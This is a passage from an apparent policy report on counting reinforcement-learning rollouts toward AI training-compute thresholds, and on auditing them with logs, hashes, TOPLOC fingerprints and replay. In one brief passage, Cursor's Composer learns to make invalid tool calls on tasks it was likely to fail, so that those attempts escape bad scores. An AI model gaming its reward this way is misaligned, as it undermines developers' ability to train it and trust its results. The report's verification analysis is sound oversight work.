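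The participants produced three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use. If the trainer trained once on each rollout it used, generating rollouts took 50–57% of the operations. Much of the waste came from oversupply, because the payment scheme rewarded participants for generating as much as they could. The European Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones. That reason applies only partly here. The trainer did choose the most useful groups from the surplus, but a smaller fleet could have kept it running at full capacity.

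Cognition, which makes coding agents, has also spread reinforcement learning across data centers, which suggests that Cursor isn't the only commercial developer working this way. The abstract of Baronio's (2026) talk, *Training Cognition SWE-1.7*, describes separate training and inference, with compressed weight updates sent between sites, but gives no locations or quantities.

### Records the runs leave behind

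All these systems record which weights generated each rollout. They also record uploads, downloads and failures so that a run can recover from a crash. The table lists the main records from the four runs with the most detail.

| Run | Policy versions | Rollouts | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Step numbers and a checksum for each copy | Files with reproducible problem choices and TOPLOC proofs | Ledger entries, signed invitations to machines, worker logs |
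| Composer 2 | A chain of patches in shared storage | Saved groups tagged with policy versions | Snapshots of coding sessions, signals to load weights, reservations for evaluations |
| Pluralis | Numbered versions and a pointer file | One stored file per group | Trainer measurements, totals for data downloaded |
| grail-v0 | One version per six-minute window | Files in each participant's own storage, with proofs | Public training logs, payment scores on a blockchain |

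The policy version is the most useful link between the two halves of a run. If logs show the trainer sending out version 412 at 14:05, an inference cluster loading it at 14:06, and rollouts tagged 412 reaching the trainer over the next 15 minutes, those entries describe one run. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) describes software from the cloud company Modal that records the version explicitly. Each rollout request names the versions it will accept, and each response includes the version the fleet used.

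Research systems keep similar records. Song and colleagues describe how the fleet in ECHO-2 returns every rollout with a version tag, and the system built by Ruan and colleagues keeps a ledger of the prompts sent to each machine. These features help with scheduling and staleness, so a developer would want them even without a legal reporting requirement.

INTELLECT-2's ledger also recorded the purpose of the work by grouping machines into pools by type of task, such as pretraining or distributed reinforcement learning. To join a pool, a machine needed a signed invitation that combined its address with the pool's identifier. The ledger therefore linked each machine to a particular kind of training, which could not have been determined from its hardware or software.

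But many of these records don't last long. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the five latest versions of the weights, which at one step every 21 minutes is less than two hours of history. The regular signals that machines sent to show they were still running also expired automatically. Cursor saved groups of rollouts so that a restarted job could reload them, and would have little use for them after training. If a single patch is missing, later versions of the weights can't be rebuilt until the next full copy.

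Records of discarded rollouts are especially easy to lose, even though the compute used to generate those rollouts can determine whether a model crosses the EU's threshold. INTELLECT-2 handled this fairly well because uploading a file created a ledger event before anyone checked it, so rejected files left a record too. If a fleet filtered its own rollouts before returning them, the trainer would have no such record of the discarded ones.

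An outsider could use a storage provider's logs to roughly estimate the size of a fleet without access to any of its chips. In the Pluralis run, the machines downloaded about 230 gigabytes of weights in total. A machine that took one full copy and then the later patches would have downloaded about 16.4 gigabytes. Dividing the total by that figure gives 14 machines, which is the correct number. The match is partly luck, since machines joined at different times and the trainer sent a few extra full copies early on.

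None of the developers has published invoices, and what invoices would reveal depends on the pricing. Cloudflare doesn't charge for downloads from the type of storage Pluralis used, so the bill would contain no charge for those 230 gigabytes. According to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, the company bills its standard inference service by the token and bills hosted training, in which it manages both the training machines and the rollouts, by the GPU-hour. A bill for GPU-hours could combine training and rollouts in one figure, and converting it to operations requires a guess about utilization.

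A bill for tokens would be much more useful. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Composer 2, generating a trillion tokens takes about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, excluding attention. The bill would still have to list rollouts separately from customer traffic, which is difficult if one company pays for both through the same account.

### What these runs leave open about the largest laboratories

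None of these accounts comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The companies that published them had reasons to. Prime Intellect and Pluralis promote decentralized training, Fireworks sells rollout capacity, and Cursor wanted to show that a smaller company could train a competitive model. The accounts show that remote rollouts work for models with up to a trillion parameters, but not how common they are at companies that disclose less about their training.

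Size could make the largest laboratories either more or less likely to generate rollouts remotely. Cassano contrasts Cursor's tens of thousands of GPUs with the millions at the big laboratories, and a company with a giant site can keep training and rollout generation in one place. It also serves many more customers, so it may have far more idle inference capacity at night. ByteDance is the closest comparison, since Ye and colleagues list generating rollouts in a separate data center as an established pattern. But that doesn't show how much of ByteDance's own training, or anyone else's, works this way.

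The records might also be harder to check at a large laboratory. Composer 2's training left records at Cursor, Fireworks and Amazon's storage service, so an inspector could compare accounts from three companies. A laboratory that owns its trainer, inference fleet and storage would hold all the records itself, and its training and inference teams wouldn't need to invoice each other.

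## Arguments for and against counting rollouts

It is hard to decide whether rollouts should count toward training compute because generating them doesn't change any weights, but the trainer needs them to compute its updates.

### The update depends on the rollouts

The simplest argument for counting rollouts is that the trainer computes its gradient from them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed every earlier Go system after learning only by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues estimate that its search through possible continuations before each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting position took about 10^11. Counting only the updates would leave out more than 99% of the compute used to produce the program.

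Erben and colleagues count this search because it passes a test they propose. The test counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts in ordinary reinforcement learning meet the second condition, since a later version of the policy would have generated different ones.

The test excludes data that could train other models just as well, so it can treat similar compute inconsistently. Direct Preference Optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, some of which the model may have written itself. Erben and colleagues treat those answers as reusable data and leave out the compute that generated them. A GRPO run could generate very similar answers, but the compute used to generate them would count. The test might also exclude the rollout compute in offline reinforcement learning,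 which uses one fixed set of rollouts. A developer could then lower its total by storing rollouts before training on them, even though it performed just as many operations.

Counting discarded rollouts is harder to justify, because the trainer doesn't learn from them directly. They can still affect the result, as in the Commission's example of picking the best 10 of 100 samples. In GRPO, an answer can influence the update even if the system drops it after scoring, because its score is part of the group average. In the earlier group of eight, each right answer had an advantage of +1.73 only because six others were wrong.

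Cursor found that discarding attempts can change a model's behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that Cursor originally threw out attempts that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a bad score. Cursor solved the problem by keeping such attempts as negative examples.

Many discarded rollouts, however, contribute nothing to training. A rollout that expires in a queue, for example, does not affect the update. The reason to count these rollouts is practical. Adding up all the tokens a fleet generated is easier than deciding which discarded rollouts were useful, and exempting useless ones would give developers a reason to classify more rollouts as useless.

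### What an exemption would encourage

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer spends on a project, including operations that weren't strictly necessary, work outside the model's own training process, and abandoned branches. It doesn't discuss rollouts specifically, but the principle covers them, including discarded ones. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue that a narrower rule would encourage developers to move compute into whatever category is exempt.

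Their example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had partly learned. This is only indirect evidence of gaming, since it concerns a published cost and not a legal threshold. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, predicted in its response to the Commission's consultation that providers "could and probably will" optimize models to stay under the EU's limit.

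An exemption for rollouts could leave most reinforcement-learning compute uncounted. Suppose the policy writes 100 answers of equal length to each problem, and the trainer learns only from the best one. Generation then takes 200N operations for every 6N used for updates, so 97% of the reinforcement-learning compute would be exempt. The developer could raise the number of answers to 1,000 without adding anything to its official total. The extra answers would bring diminishing gains, but the developer would need only more chip time to generate them.

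The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, proposed a narrower count in its 2024 brief. The Forum would exclude discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Like the Commission, it would exclude recomputed activations. Developers could use any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one base model crossed a threshold, the developer would have to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

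The brief doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Its reasoning supports counting the rollouts a model learns from, since they make the model more capable, but discarded rollouts resemble the branches the brief excludes. A developer might try to use the 5% allowance to leave out all rollouts, although the Forum's examples of what the allowance covers are minor parts of the calculation, such as layer normalization. At a retention rate of 0.25, rollouts stay below 5% of the total as long as reinforcement learning uses less than about a tenth as many operations as pretraining. In the worked example, rollouts are nearly 8% of the total.

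Casper and colleagues argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. But counting entire projects would effectively lower the existing thresholds. If the final run uses about a tenth of a project's compute, as Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI suggests, the total would be about ten times larger. Counting rollouts raises the total in the worked example by only 8%, so a legislator could include them without rethinking the threshold.

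Casper and colleagues allow some exemptions, including one for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety training because it can also improve capabilities, and the two effects are hard to separate. The exemption would be especially hard to apply to reinforcement learning if one batch contained both refusal and programming tasks.

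### Rollouts and customer service use the same operation

A developer could object that a forward pass is the same calculation whether its output goes to a customer or a trainer. The chips, software and model can all be identical, and the pass doesn't change any weights. If serving a million tokens to customers doesn't count as training, counting a million tokens of rollouts may seem arbitrary.

Excluding rollouts because they are the same operation as ordinary inference would also exclude a third of conventional training compute. The 6N rule counts 6N FLOPs per token, and 2N of those are for the trainer's own forward pass, which is also the same operation. That pass counts because the trainer uses the result to change the model. Rollouts meet the same standard, unlike ordinary answers to customers.

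### How difficult rollouts are to track

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission not to make providers track the compute used to generate synthetic data. It names no author, but its requests on behalf of "proprietary platform services" suggest it came from a company that hosts models for others, or a group that represents such companies. It argues that developers are unlikely to use an entire generated dataset, and that isolating the compute used to generate part of one is technically infeasible. The Commission kept the requirement.

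The argument is fairly convincing for pretraining, where a developer may combine text from many models and filter it repeatedly until nobody knows which model wrote what. Developers usually have better records for reinforcement learning, including which policy version generated each rollout. Because the Commission decided to count discarded data, they also don't have to isolate the compute behind the rollouts they kept, and can get a basic estimate from the model's active parameters and the total number of tokens generated. The submission itself points out that providers will already have to track training compute to work out energy use.

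Erben and colleagues also point out that a finished dataset doesn't reveal how much compute went into it, because a developer may generate 10 or 100 answers for each one it keeps. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider who has only the dataset, but not for a developer that counted tokens as the fleet generated them.

Erben and colleagues would also excuse providers from detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. At a retention rate of 0.25, this allowance would cover rollouts until reinforcement learning used about half as many operations as pretraining. It would save many developers work but produce some wrong results near the threshold, as in the worked example. They think errors of this size are acceptable because thresholds distinguish between models that differ by factors of ten.

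FIZ Karlsruhe argues that authorities and courts would also find FLOP totals expensive to determine, and that other approaches would take less time. This objection applies to compute thresholds in general, but remote rollouts strengthen it because they spread the evidence over more sites and companies.

### Whether all training compute should have equal weight

Even an accurate count of rollouts could mislead if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for pretraining. In an article written with Google DeepMind authors, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's first reasoning model set to think for longer. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI argues that using the same small amount of extra compute for more pretraining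 would have made almost no difference.

The comparison is rough because it relies on Epoch AI's guesses about o1's base model and reasoning training. Some of the improvement also came from o1-high using more compute on each answer, rather than from training.

If the result is broadly right, it supports giving reinforcement learning more weight, not excluding rollouts. Excluding them would give them a weight of zero and lower the totals of reasoning models, whose abilities a plain sum already underestimates.

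Choosing the right weight would be very difficult. Suppose OpenAI would have needed ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute in total to get the same improvement from pretraining alone, and that reasoning training took a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Each reinforcement-learning operation would then be worth 90 pretraining operations. But the tenfold figure is only an assumption, and the true figure could be quite different for science questions than for mathematics problems.

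How much a run gains also depends on the starting model, so a single weight for rollout compute would not suit both DeepSeek's run and INTELLECT-2. On the AIME, DeepSeek's run gained 62 percentage points from a pretrained model, while INTELLECT-2 gained about two from a model that could already reason well.

A weight would also exaggerate the importance of waste. If a regulator multiplied the reinforcement-learning compute in the worked example by ten, that compute would count as 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than pretraining, and discarded rollouts would make up 6 × 10^24 FLOP of it.

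Epoch AI recommends research into better measures, more testing of finished models, and possibly rules for particular applications or whole companies, but it doesn't propose specific weights. It still thinks compute totals can help identify models that need scrutiny. Reporting reinforcement learning compute separately would help, because a regulator could choose to test a model that used an unusually large amount of it even if the combined total was below the threshold.

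### Applying one test to hard cases

The argument that updates depend on rollouts suggests a general test, which is to count any computation without which the update would not have been possible. Compute for rollouts that the trainer used counts under this test. The answer is less clear when the computation also had another purpose, when another company performed it, or when it affected the model only indirectly.

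Cursor uses sessions with real customers to train Composer, a practice that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and turns customers' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being updated. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in customers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

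These updates would have been impossible without the sessions, so the sessions count under the test. Cursor would have generated the same text for its customers anyway, but this doesn't affect what the model learned from it. The compute is also fairly small. If a model with 32 billion active parameters generated 5 billion tokens per five-hour cycle for a year, generation would take about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the EU's threshold.

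Sessions that the developer doesn't use are a bigger problem. Jackson and colleagues write that customer use amounts to trillions of tokens. If every session Cursor could have trained on counted as a discarded rollout, almost all inference for customers would count as training. One reasonable limit would be to count only sessions that enter the training pipeline, including those that a later filter removes.

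If a developer evaluates its policy on programming tasks and later adds the successful attempts to its training data, compute that was originally exempt becomes part of the total, because training updates now depend on those attempts. The developer can only correct the total if it kept a record of the tokens.

Evaluations can also shape a model without providing training data. If a developer trains ten versions and releases the one that scores best, the evaluation determines which version customers receive, even though it wasn't needed to compute any of the updates. The test misses this because it covers only what was needed to make an update.

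**Rollouts from another company.** Fireworks generated rollouts from Cursor's own policy, and Cursor's updates depended on them as much as if Cursor had owned the chips. Casper and colleagues would count compute that a developer buys, and they treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

Compute is harder to count when a developer buys a finished dataset generated by another company's model. The buyer may not know how large the model was or how many attempts the seller discarded. If the seller kept one token in ten, an estimate based on the dataset would be ten times too low. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on context and the market price of compute. If five developers bought the same dataset, each would count the compute used to generate it. This is fine for judging each model separately, but the five totals would add up to more compute than was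 actually used.

Erben and colleagues would treat data that developers generate the same as data they buy, and would exclude both if the data is reusable. Casper and colleagues would count both but exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others. To stop developers from publishing their own material just to qualify for the exemption, they suggest counting anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began.

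Human-written solutions take no compute to generate, so a rule that counts rollouts gives developers some reason to pay people instead. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute partly because of this tradeoff.

**Failed runs.** If a developer abandons a run and starts again, the new updates don't depend on the old ones, so the test excludes the failed run. The Forum would exclude it too, as would Erben and colleagues. But if the developer carries out the same training five times and releases the best result, it needed several runs to have a choice, even though it could have produced that result without the other four.

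The same problem arises when a developer keeps the best 10 of 100 answers. Removing any one of the 90 rejected answers wouldn't change the top 10, but generating only 10 answers would. So the result depends on whether someone applies the test to each rejected answer or to all 90 together. The Commission counts discarded samples but excludes failed experiments, a distinction that can't be settled with this test.

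If a task has no automatic check, the trainer can't compute an update without a grader's scores, so running the grader counts under the test. But the grader couldn't have produced those scores without its own training, which depended on earlier computations, so the test has no stopping point. The dependence can even be circular, because DeepSeek-R1 started from DeepSeek-V3's base model and then helped train the finished V3.

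For a grader that is no longer learning, Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run it, but not to train it. They would include its training if the grader and the main model improved each other during the same process. They exclude other grader training on the grounds that nobody can reliably measure how much it contributed to the final model's ability. The omission could still be important, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

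### Four counting rules compared

A regulator could count only the compute used for updates, add the compute used to generate the tokens that the trainer retained, or add the compute used to generate all tokens. It could also require separate figures for updates and generation. The table shows how much of the reinforcement-learning compute each rule would include at three retention rates, assuming one training pass over each retained token. The last column gives the worked example's total, including pretraining.

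| Rule | Retention rate 1 | Retention rate 0.25 | Retention rate 0.01 | Total in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 75% | 43% | 3% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Updates and retained tokens | 100% | 57% | 4% | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Updates and all generated tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Separate figures for both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^23 |

Counting only updates is the easiest rule to check, because the trainer's records contain most of the necessary information. It is also the easiest to game, because a developer can generate more answers and train on fewer of them without breaking any rule or making a false statement.

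Counting retained tokens does little to solve this problem. At a retention rate of 0.01, it includes only 4% of the compute, compared with 3% under the updates-only rule. The rule is still fairly easy to check because every retained rollout reaches the trainer.

If all generated tokens count, a developer cannot lower its total by training on only a few of them. It would have to generate less, switch to exempt sources of data, or misreport rollouts as something else, such as customer service. Checking the total takes a lot of work because it requires records from every inference fleet, including records of rollouts that never reached the trainer.

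Counting all rollouts, including discarded ones, measures compute accurately, but it can overstate a model's capabilities if the developer discards many of them. Suppose two developers train on the same number of tokens, but one keeps every rollout it generates and the other keeps a tenth. The second developer's reinforcement-learning compute total is more than three times as large, even if the two models are equally capable.

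Separate figures would let a regulator see that difference. With one training pass per retained token, the retention rate is the update compute divided by three times the rollout compute. In the worked example, this is 6 × 10^23 divided by 2.4 × 10^24, or 0.25. Reporting the figures separately takes the same records as counting all generated tokens, and the developer reports only one more number.

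A threshold still needs a single total, so the law could use the sum of the two figures to decide whether its duties apply, while also requiring developers to report each figure separately. Casper and colleagues propose such itemized reports, in which developers would justify their estimates and exemptions. If a developer reported a much higher retention rate than was reported for similar runs, the regulator would have a specific reason to ask for the inference fleet's records.

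## Auditing the link from records and recomputed samples

To link an inference fleet and a trainer to the same run, an inspector with access to both must show that the fleet generated text with weights the trainer had just produced, and that the trainer used that text in training. Measuring how much text the fleet generated is a separate task, because a developer could supply accurate records of some rollouts and omit the rest.

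### Matching versions and batches between the sites

The inspector first lists everything that could have taken part: the chips at each site, contracts for rented chips, accounts with companies that sell inference, and cloud storage accounts. The storage accounts matter because the two halves of a run may never connect directly, as in the Composer 2 and Pluralis runs. Their download logs could also reveal a machine that belongs to none of the listed fleets. Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors with access to data centers could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

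The inspector then needs a fingerprint of every policy version, such as a cryptographic hash, the kind of checksum that INTELLECT-2's machines used to detect damaged copies. The trainer computes the hash of each version it sends, the fleet computes the hash of each version it loads, and the inspector compares them. The sparse patches that Miahi and Belilovsky designed include a hash of the complete updated weights, so saving the patches also saves a fingerprint of each version. If a fleet converts the weights to another number format, the inspector has to repeat the conversion before comparing hashes.

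A match proves only that both sites held the same weights, which would also be true if the fleet were serving a finished model to customers. The number and timing of the matches are stronger evidence that the fleet is contributing to training. With an update every ten minutes, the fleet in the worked example would load about 4,300 versions in a month, each soon after the trainer made it. But a fleet that only evaluates the model's progress might also load many versions, so the inspector has to trace the rollouts from the fleet to the trainer.

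For each batch of rollouts, the fleet's log should contain the file's hash, the token count, the time and the policy version. The trainer should have logged the same hash when the batch arrived. If a batch left the fleet but never reached the trainer, the developer discarded it or sent it somewhere else. If the trainer received a batch that isn't in the fleet's log, a second fleet may have generated it.

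A rollout can span more than one policy version, as in Composer 2's run and the one described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), so the log needs to record which version generated each segment. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a method that cuts off the end of an unfinished rollout if it no longer fits the updated policy. The fleet has already used compute to generate those tokens, so its count should include them even though the trainer never uses them.

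The inspector could also repeat an update from one version of the weights, the stored optimizer state and the recorded batch. This should produce the next version of the weights, which would prove that the rollouts changed the model. In the worked example, one update takes about 130 chip-hours. However, methods for checking training are less mature than those for checking inference, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests starting with inference.

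### Reconciling tokens with chip-hours

Matching batches links the two sites but doesn't show that the fleet's records are complete. For that, the inspector can calculate how much the fleet should have generated. In the worked example, the trainer learned from 1 trillion tokens at a retention rate of 25%:

1 trillion ÷ 0.25 = 4 trillion tokens generated

By the earlier estimate, generating the rollouts takes about 3,090 chips running for 30 days at 10% utilization, or 2.2 million chip-hours. Each chip generates about 500 tokens per second. The inspector compares these figures with the fleet's token counts and with the chip-hours in its scheduling logs and invoices.

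If the fleet reports half as much, 2 trillion tokens from 1,545 chips, its own figures are still consistent, since 1,545 chips at 10% utilization would generate 2 trillion tokens in a month. The gap appears only when the fleet's figures are compared with the trainer's. The lower report would also benefit the developer, because it reduces the model's total from 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP to exactly 10^25, and the EU presumes systemic risk only above 10^25.

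The report could still be honest, so the inspector would ask about each possible explanation:

| Possible explanation | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| The trainer kept half the tokens, not a quarter | Scores and lengths of rejected rollouts |
| The trainer used each kept token twice, so it learned from only 0.5 trillion different tokens | Rollout identifiers for each update |
| Another fleet generated the other 2 trillion tokens | Download logs for the weights, and batches with no matching record at the known fleet |
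| The operator logged half its rollout work as customer service | Records of what the remaining chips were doing, and a sample of their output |

A different mismatch would arise if the fleet reported all 4 trillion tokens but only 1,545 chips. Each chip would then have generated 1,000 tokens per second, which requires 20% utilization. That is plausible, so the inspector could check the speed by running the same model on a few of the fleet's machines, with rollouts of similar length.

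The operator shouldn't control this test, because it could make the chips look slower than they are and so hide time spent on unreported rollouts. If the chips could generate 1,000 tokens per second but the test showed 500, 4 trillion tokens would seem to take up a full month of chip time when the fleet had generated 8 trillion.

### How TOPLOC fingerprints inference

Token counts and hashes don't prove that a particular model processed a particular text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a fingerprint for this purpose, which INTELLECT-2 used to check rollouts from volunteers.

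Before a model chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, the list has 4,096 numbers. Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records the values and positions of the 128 numbers furthest from zero. It uses these because rounding affects them least.

TOPLOC saves space by storing the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The resulting fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full hidden states. For the worked example's 4 trillion tokens, the fingerprints would total about 32 terabytes, roughly the same size as the rollouts stored at eight bytes per token.

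A second machine checks a fingerprint by running the recorded text through the stated model, finding the 128 largest values, and comparing them with the values from the polynomial. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much on average. Checking is much faster than generation because the tokens are already known.

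In tests with different types and numbers of chips, at most 20 of the 128 exponents differed. Using different attention software raised the maximum to 28. At least 67 differed when the fleet secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when it used another model. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the cutoffs after analyzing the same kind of results, so the zero error rate may not hold for other models and systems.

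Jaghouar and colleagues report that producing the fingerprints slowed INTELLECT-2's generation by only about 1%. Checking a random sample of the submitted rollouts typically took less than a minute. INTELLECT-2 is the best demonstration so far of checking remote rollouts during a real training run.

Prime Intellect used these checks to catch volunteers who claimed credit for work they hadn't done. In a compute audit, however, a developer near a threshold might want to hide work it did. A valid fingerprint can only confirm a recorded rollout, so the checks wouldn't reveal rollouts the developer left out of its records.

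### What a replay can prove

In a replay, the inspector recomputes a recorded rollout with the policy version said to have produced it. The result may differ slightly from the record even if the record is true. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many answers the chip is generating at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even though the model was set to pick the most likely token every time.

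*LLM-42* (2026) explains why such small errors have large effects. The next token is usually the same in both runs, but once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. A replay avoids this by feeding in the recorded tokens and checking the model's calculations at each position. *IMMACULATE* (2026) distinguishes rounding from cheating by the errors each produces. Rounding errors have a stable, predictable distribution, while replacing the model or sharply reducing its precision causes much larger differences.

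A matching hidden state doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone could write anything, run it through the right model and get hidden states that match. A developer could use this to pass off a small model's text as the policy's output. INTELLECT-2 partly guarded against this by also checking whether the policy gave the chosen tokens plausible probabilities.

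Token-DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, also checks the random choice of tokens. The fleet records the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. The inspector repeats the draws with the same seed to see which token the model should have picked. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token doesn't match, the method measures how close the recorded token came to being picked.

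With the cutoff set so that 1% of honest samples fail, Token-DiFR almost always detected a model compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's cache of earlier tokens in 8-bit format. An 8,000-token rollout is long enough for either test. The method was less reliable for a 30-billion-parameter model on mixed hardware, where it missed a small change in how randomly the model chose tokens.

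The tests compared different settings of the same models, while an inspector of a training run may need to distinguish versions that are one update apart. About 99% of the 16-bit weights are identical in two such versions. Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes from further training are much harder to detect than a different model. A replay that tolerates rounding errors may therefore accept a rollout from version 412 as one from version 413, so the inspector has to identify the exact version from the hashes and logs. This hardly matters for counting compute, because both versions use the same number of operations per token.

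Exact replay is a stricter test that would require every bit to match. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical results from repeated runs by keeping the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips the same. Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a fleet is running, so the fleet would have to log one extra number for each forward pass. Results were not identical for some integer-weight programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

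The inspector doesn't need the same kind of chips that generated the rollouts. Cankaya wrote software that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. It reproduced a full forward pass of a model with 4 billion parameters. Nobody has optimized the software for speed, and the models in large training runs are far bigger.

Exact replay could also help with the chip-hour calculation. Generating more answers at once raises utilization and usually changes the rounding errors, so an operator that understated its batch size would risk a mismatch, although neighboring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results.

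*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of records needed for exact replay, including driver versions, cache state and request order. It warns that even with all of them, results can differ if one operation is unpredictable or the two systems aren't equivalent. Rollouts that span several policy versions further complicate replay. The Mellum2 system recomputes its stored calculations after each change of weights, so an inspector can do the same. If a fleet kept calculations from the old weights, an exact replay would have to reproduce the mixture of old and new calculations.

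### How many rollouts to check

Recomputing every rollout would be expensive, but a random sample can reveal widespread false records. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula assumes that replaying a false record always reveals it. It doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,000 checks work as well for 500 million rollouts as for 5 million.

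| Rollouts checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Chip-hours in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 4.4 |

The percentages are from Cankaya's system overview. The chip-hours are based on an assumed 8,000 tokens per rollout and a fast replay at 30% utilization. Even 3,000 checks would take a tiny fraction of the 2.2 million chip-hours used for generation.

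To check a rollout, the inspector also needs the weights of the policy version that generated it. A random sample of 3,000 rollouts would come from about 2,200 of the 4,300 policy versions. The simplest way to reconstruct those versions is to start with the first full copy, apply the saved patches in order and stop at each version in the sample. Choosing 100 rollouts from each of just 30 versions would be easier but much weaker. If a developer had falsified all the records for 1% of the versions, the inspector would miss them 74% of the time.

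The developer must keep these records, many of which a system would normally delete. In the worked example, the patches take about 8 terabytes, the rollouts 32 and the TOPLOC fingerprints another 32. These would fit on four 20-terabyte disks. The developer should submit hashes of the records before the inspector picks the sample, so that the developer can't rewrite the selected ones.

False alarms make small amounts of cheating harder to find. If 1% of honest rollouts fail the test, 3,000 checks will produce about 30 failures, give or take five. If 1% of the records were false, they would add about 30 more failures, which the inspector would notice. If only 0.1% were false, they would add about three, which could easily be chance. The inspector could then repeat the failed checks on the same type of chip or try an exact replay. Cankaya's system overview recommends agreeing in advance on how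 to handle such cases, because a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a software error.

Checking recorded rollouts won't reveal unrecorded ones, so the inspector can also pick random chips and times and ask for proof of what each chip was doing. Suppose a developer has a pool of 10,000 chips and has logged 1,545 rollout chips as serving customers. Thirty random checks would have a 99% chance of catching at least one mislabeled chip. The inspector could then replay that chip's output with both the customer model and the policy to see which one the output matches.

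### What the main verification proposals offer

Three long reports on verifying international AI agreements describe many of these methods, but none gives rollouts a category of its own.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks: checking that (1) declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, (2) they have the required properties, (3) known data centers have no unexplained activity, and (4) nobody is hiding other data centers or large collections of chips. Replaying rollouts is part of the first task, and reconciling chip-hours is part of the third.

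A RAND report by Baker and colleagues proposes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical ones until researchers solve several open problems. The report covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. The worked example's fleet runs for one month, so it would be at or below the lower limit if inspectors considered it separately from pretraining.

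Scher and Thiergart's report for MIRI comes closest to the chip-hour calculation. A data center would keep a register of its chips' work, and inspectors would re-run part of that work in a facility that both sides trust. The data center would then show that too few chip-hours remained for a prohibited training run. This works for reinforcement learning only if the register counts rollouts as training. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and note that later agreements may need to cover inference or post-training.

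Limiting the data that enters and leaves a group of, for example, 128 chips is one of the more promising proposals, but it would do little to stop remote rollouts. The limit would let the group serve text to users but not exchange gradients, and a rollout fleet also mostly sends text. In the worked example, 128 chips would send about 0.5 megabytes of rollouts per second and receive weight patches averaging 3.2 megabytes per second, far less than conventional distributed training needs.

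*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers can spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency. It concludes that rules must cover small sites as well as large ones, which applies to a run with a modest trainer and a remote fleet. The report proposes installing monitoring hardware in each data center and creating a shared facility where both sides can check computations without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't verify detailed rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

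### Trade secrets and customer privacy

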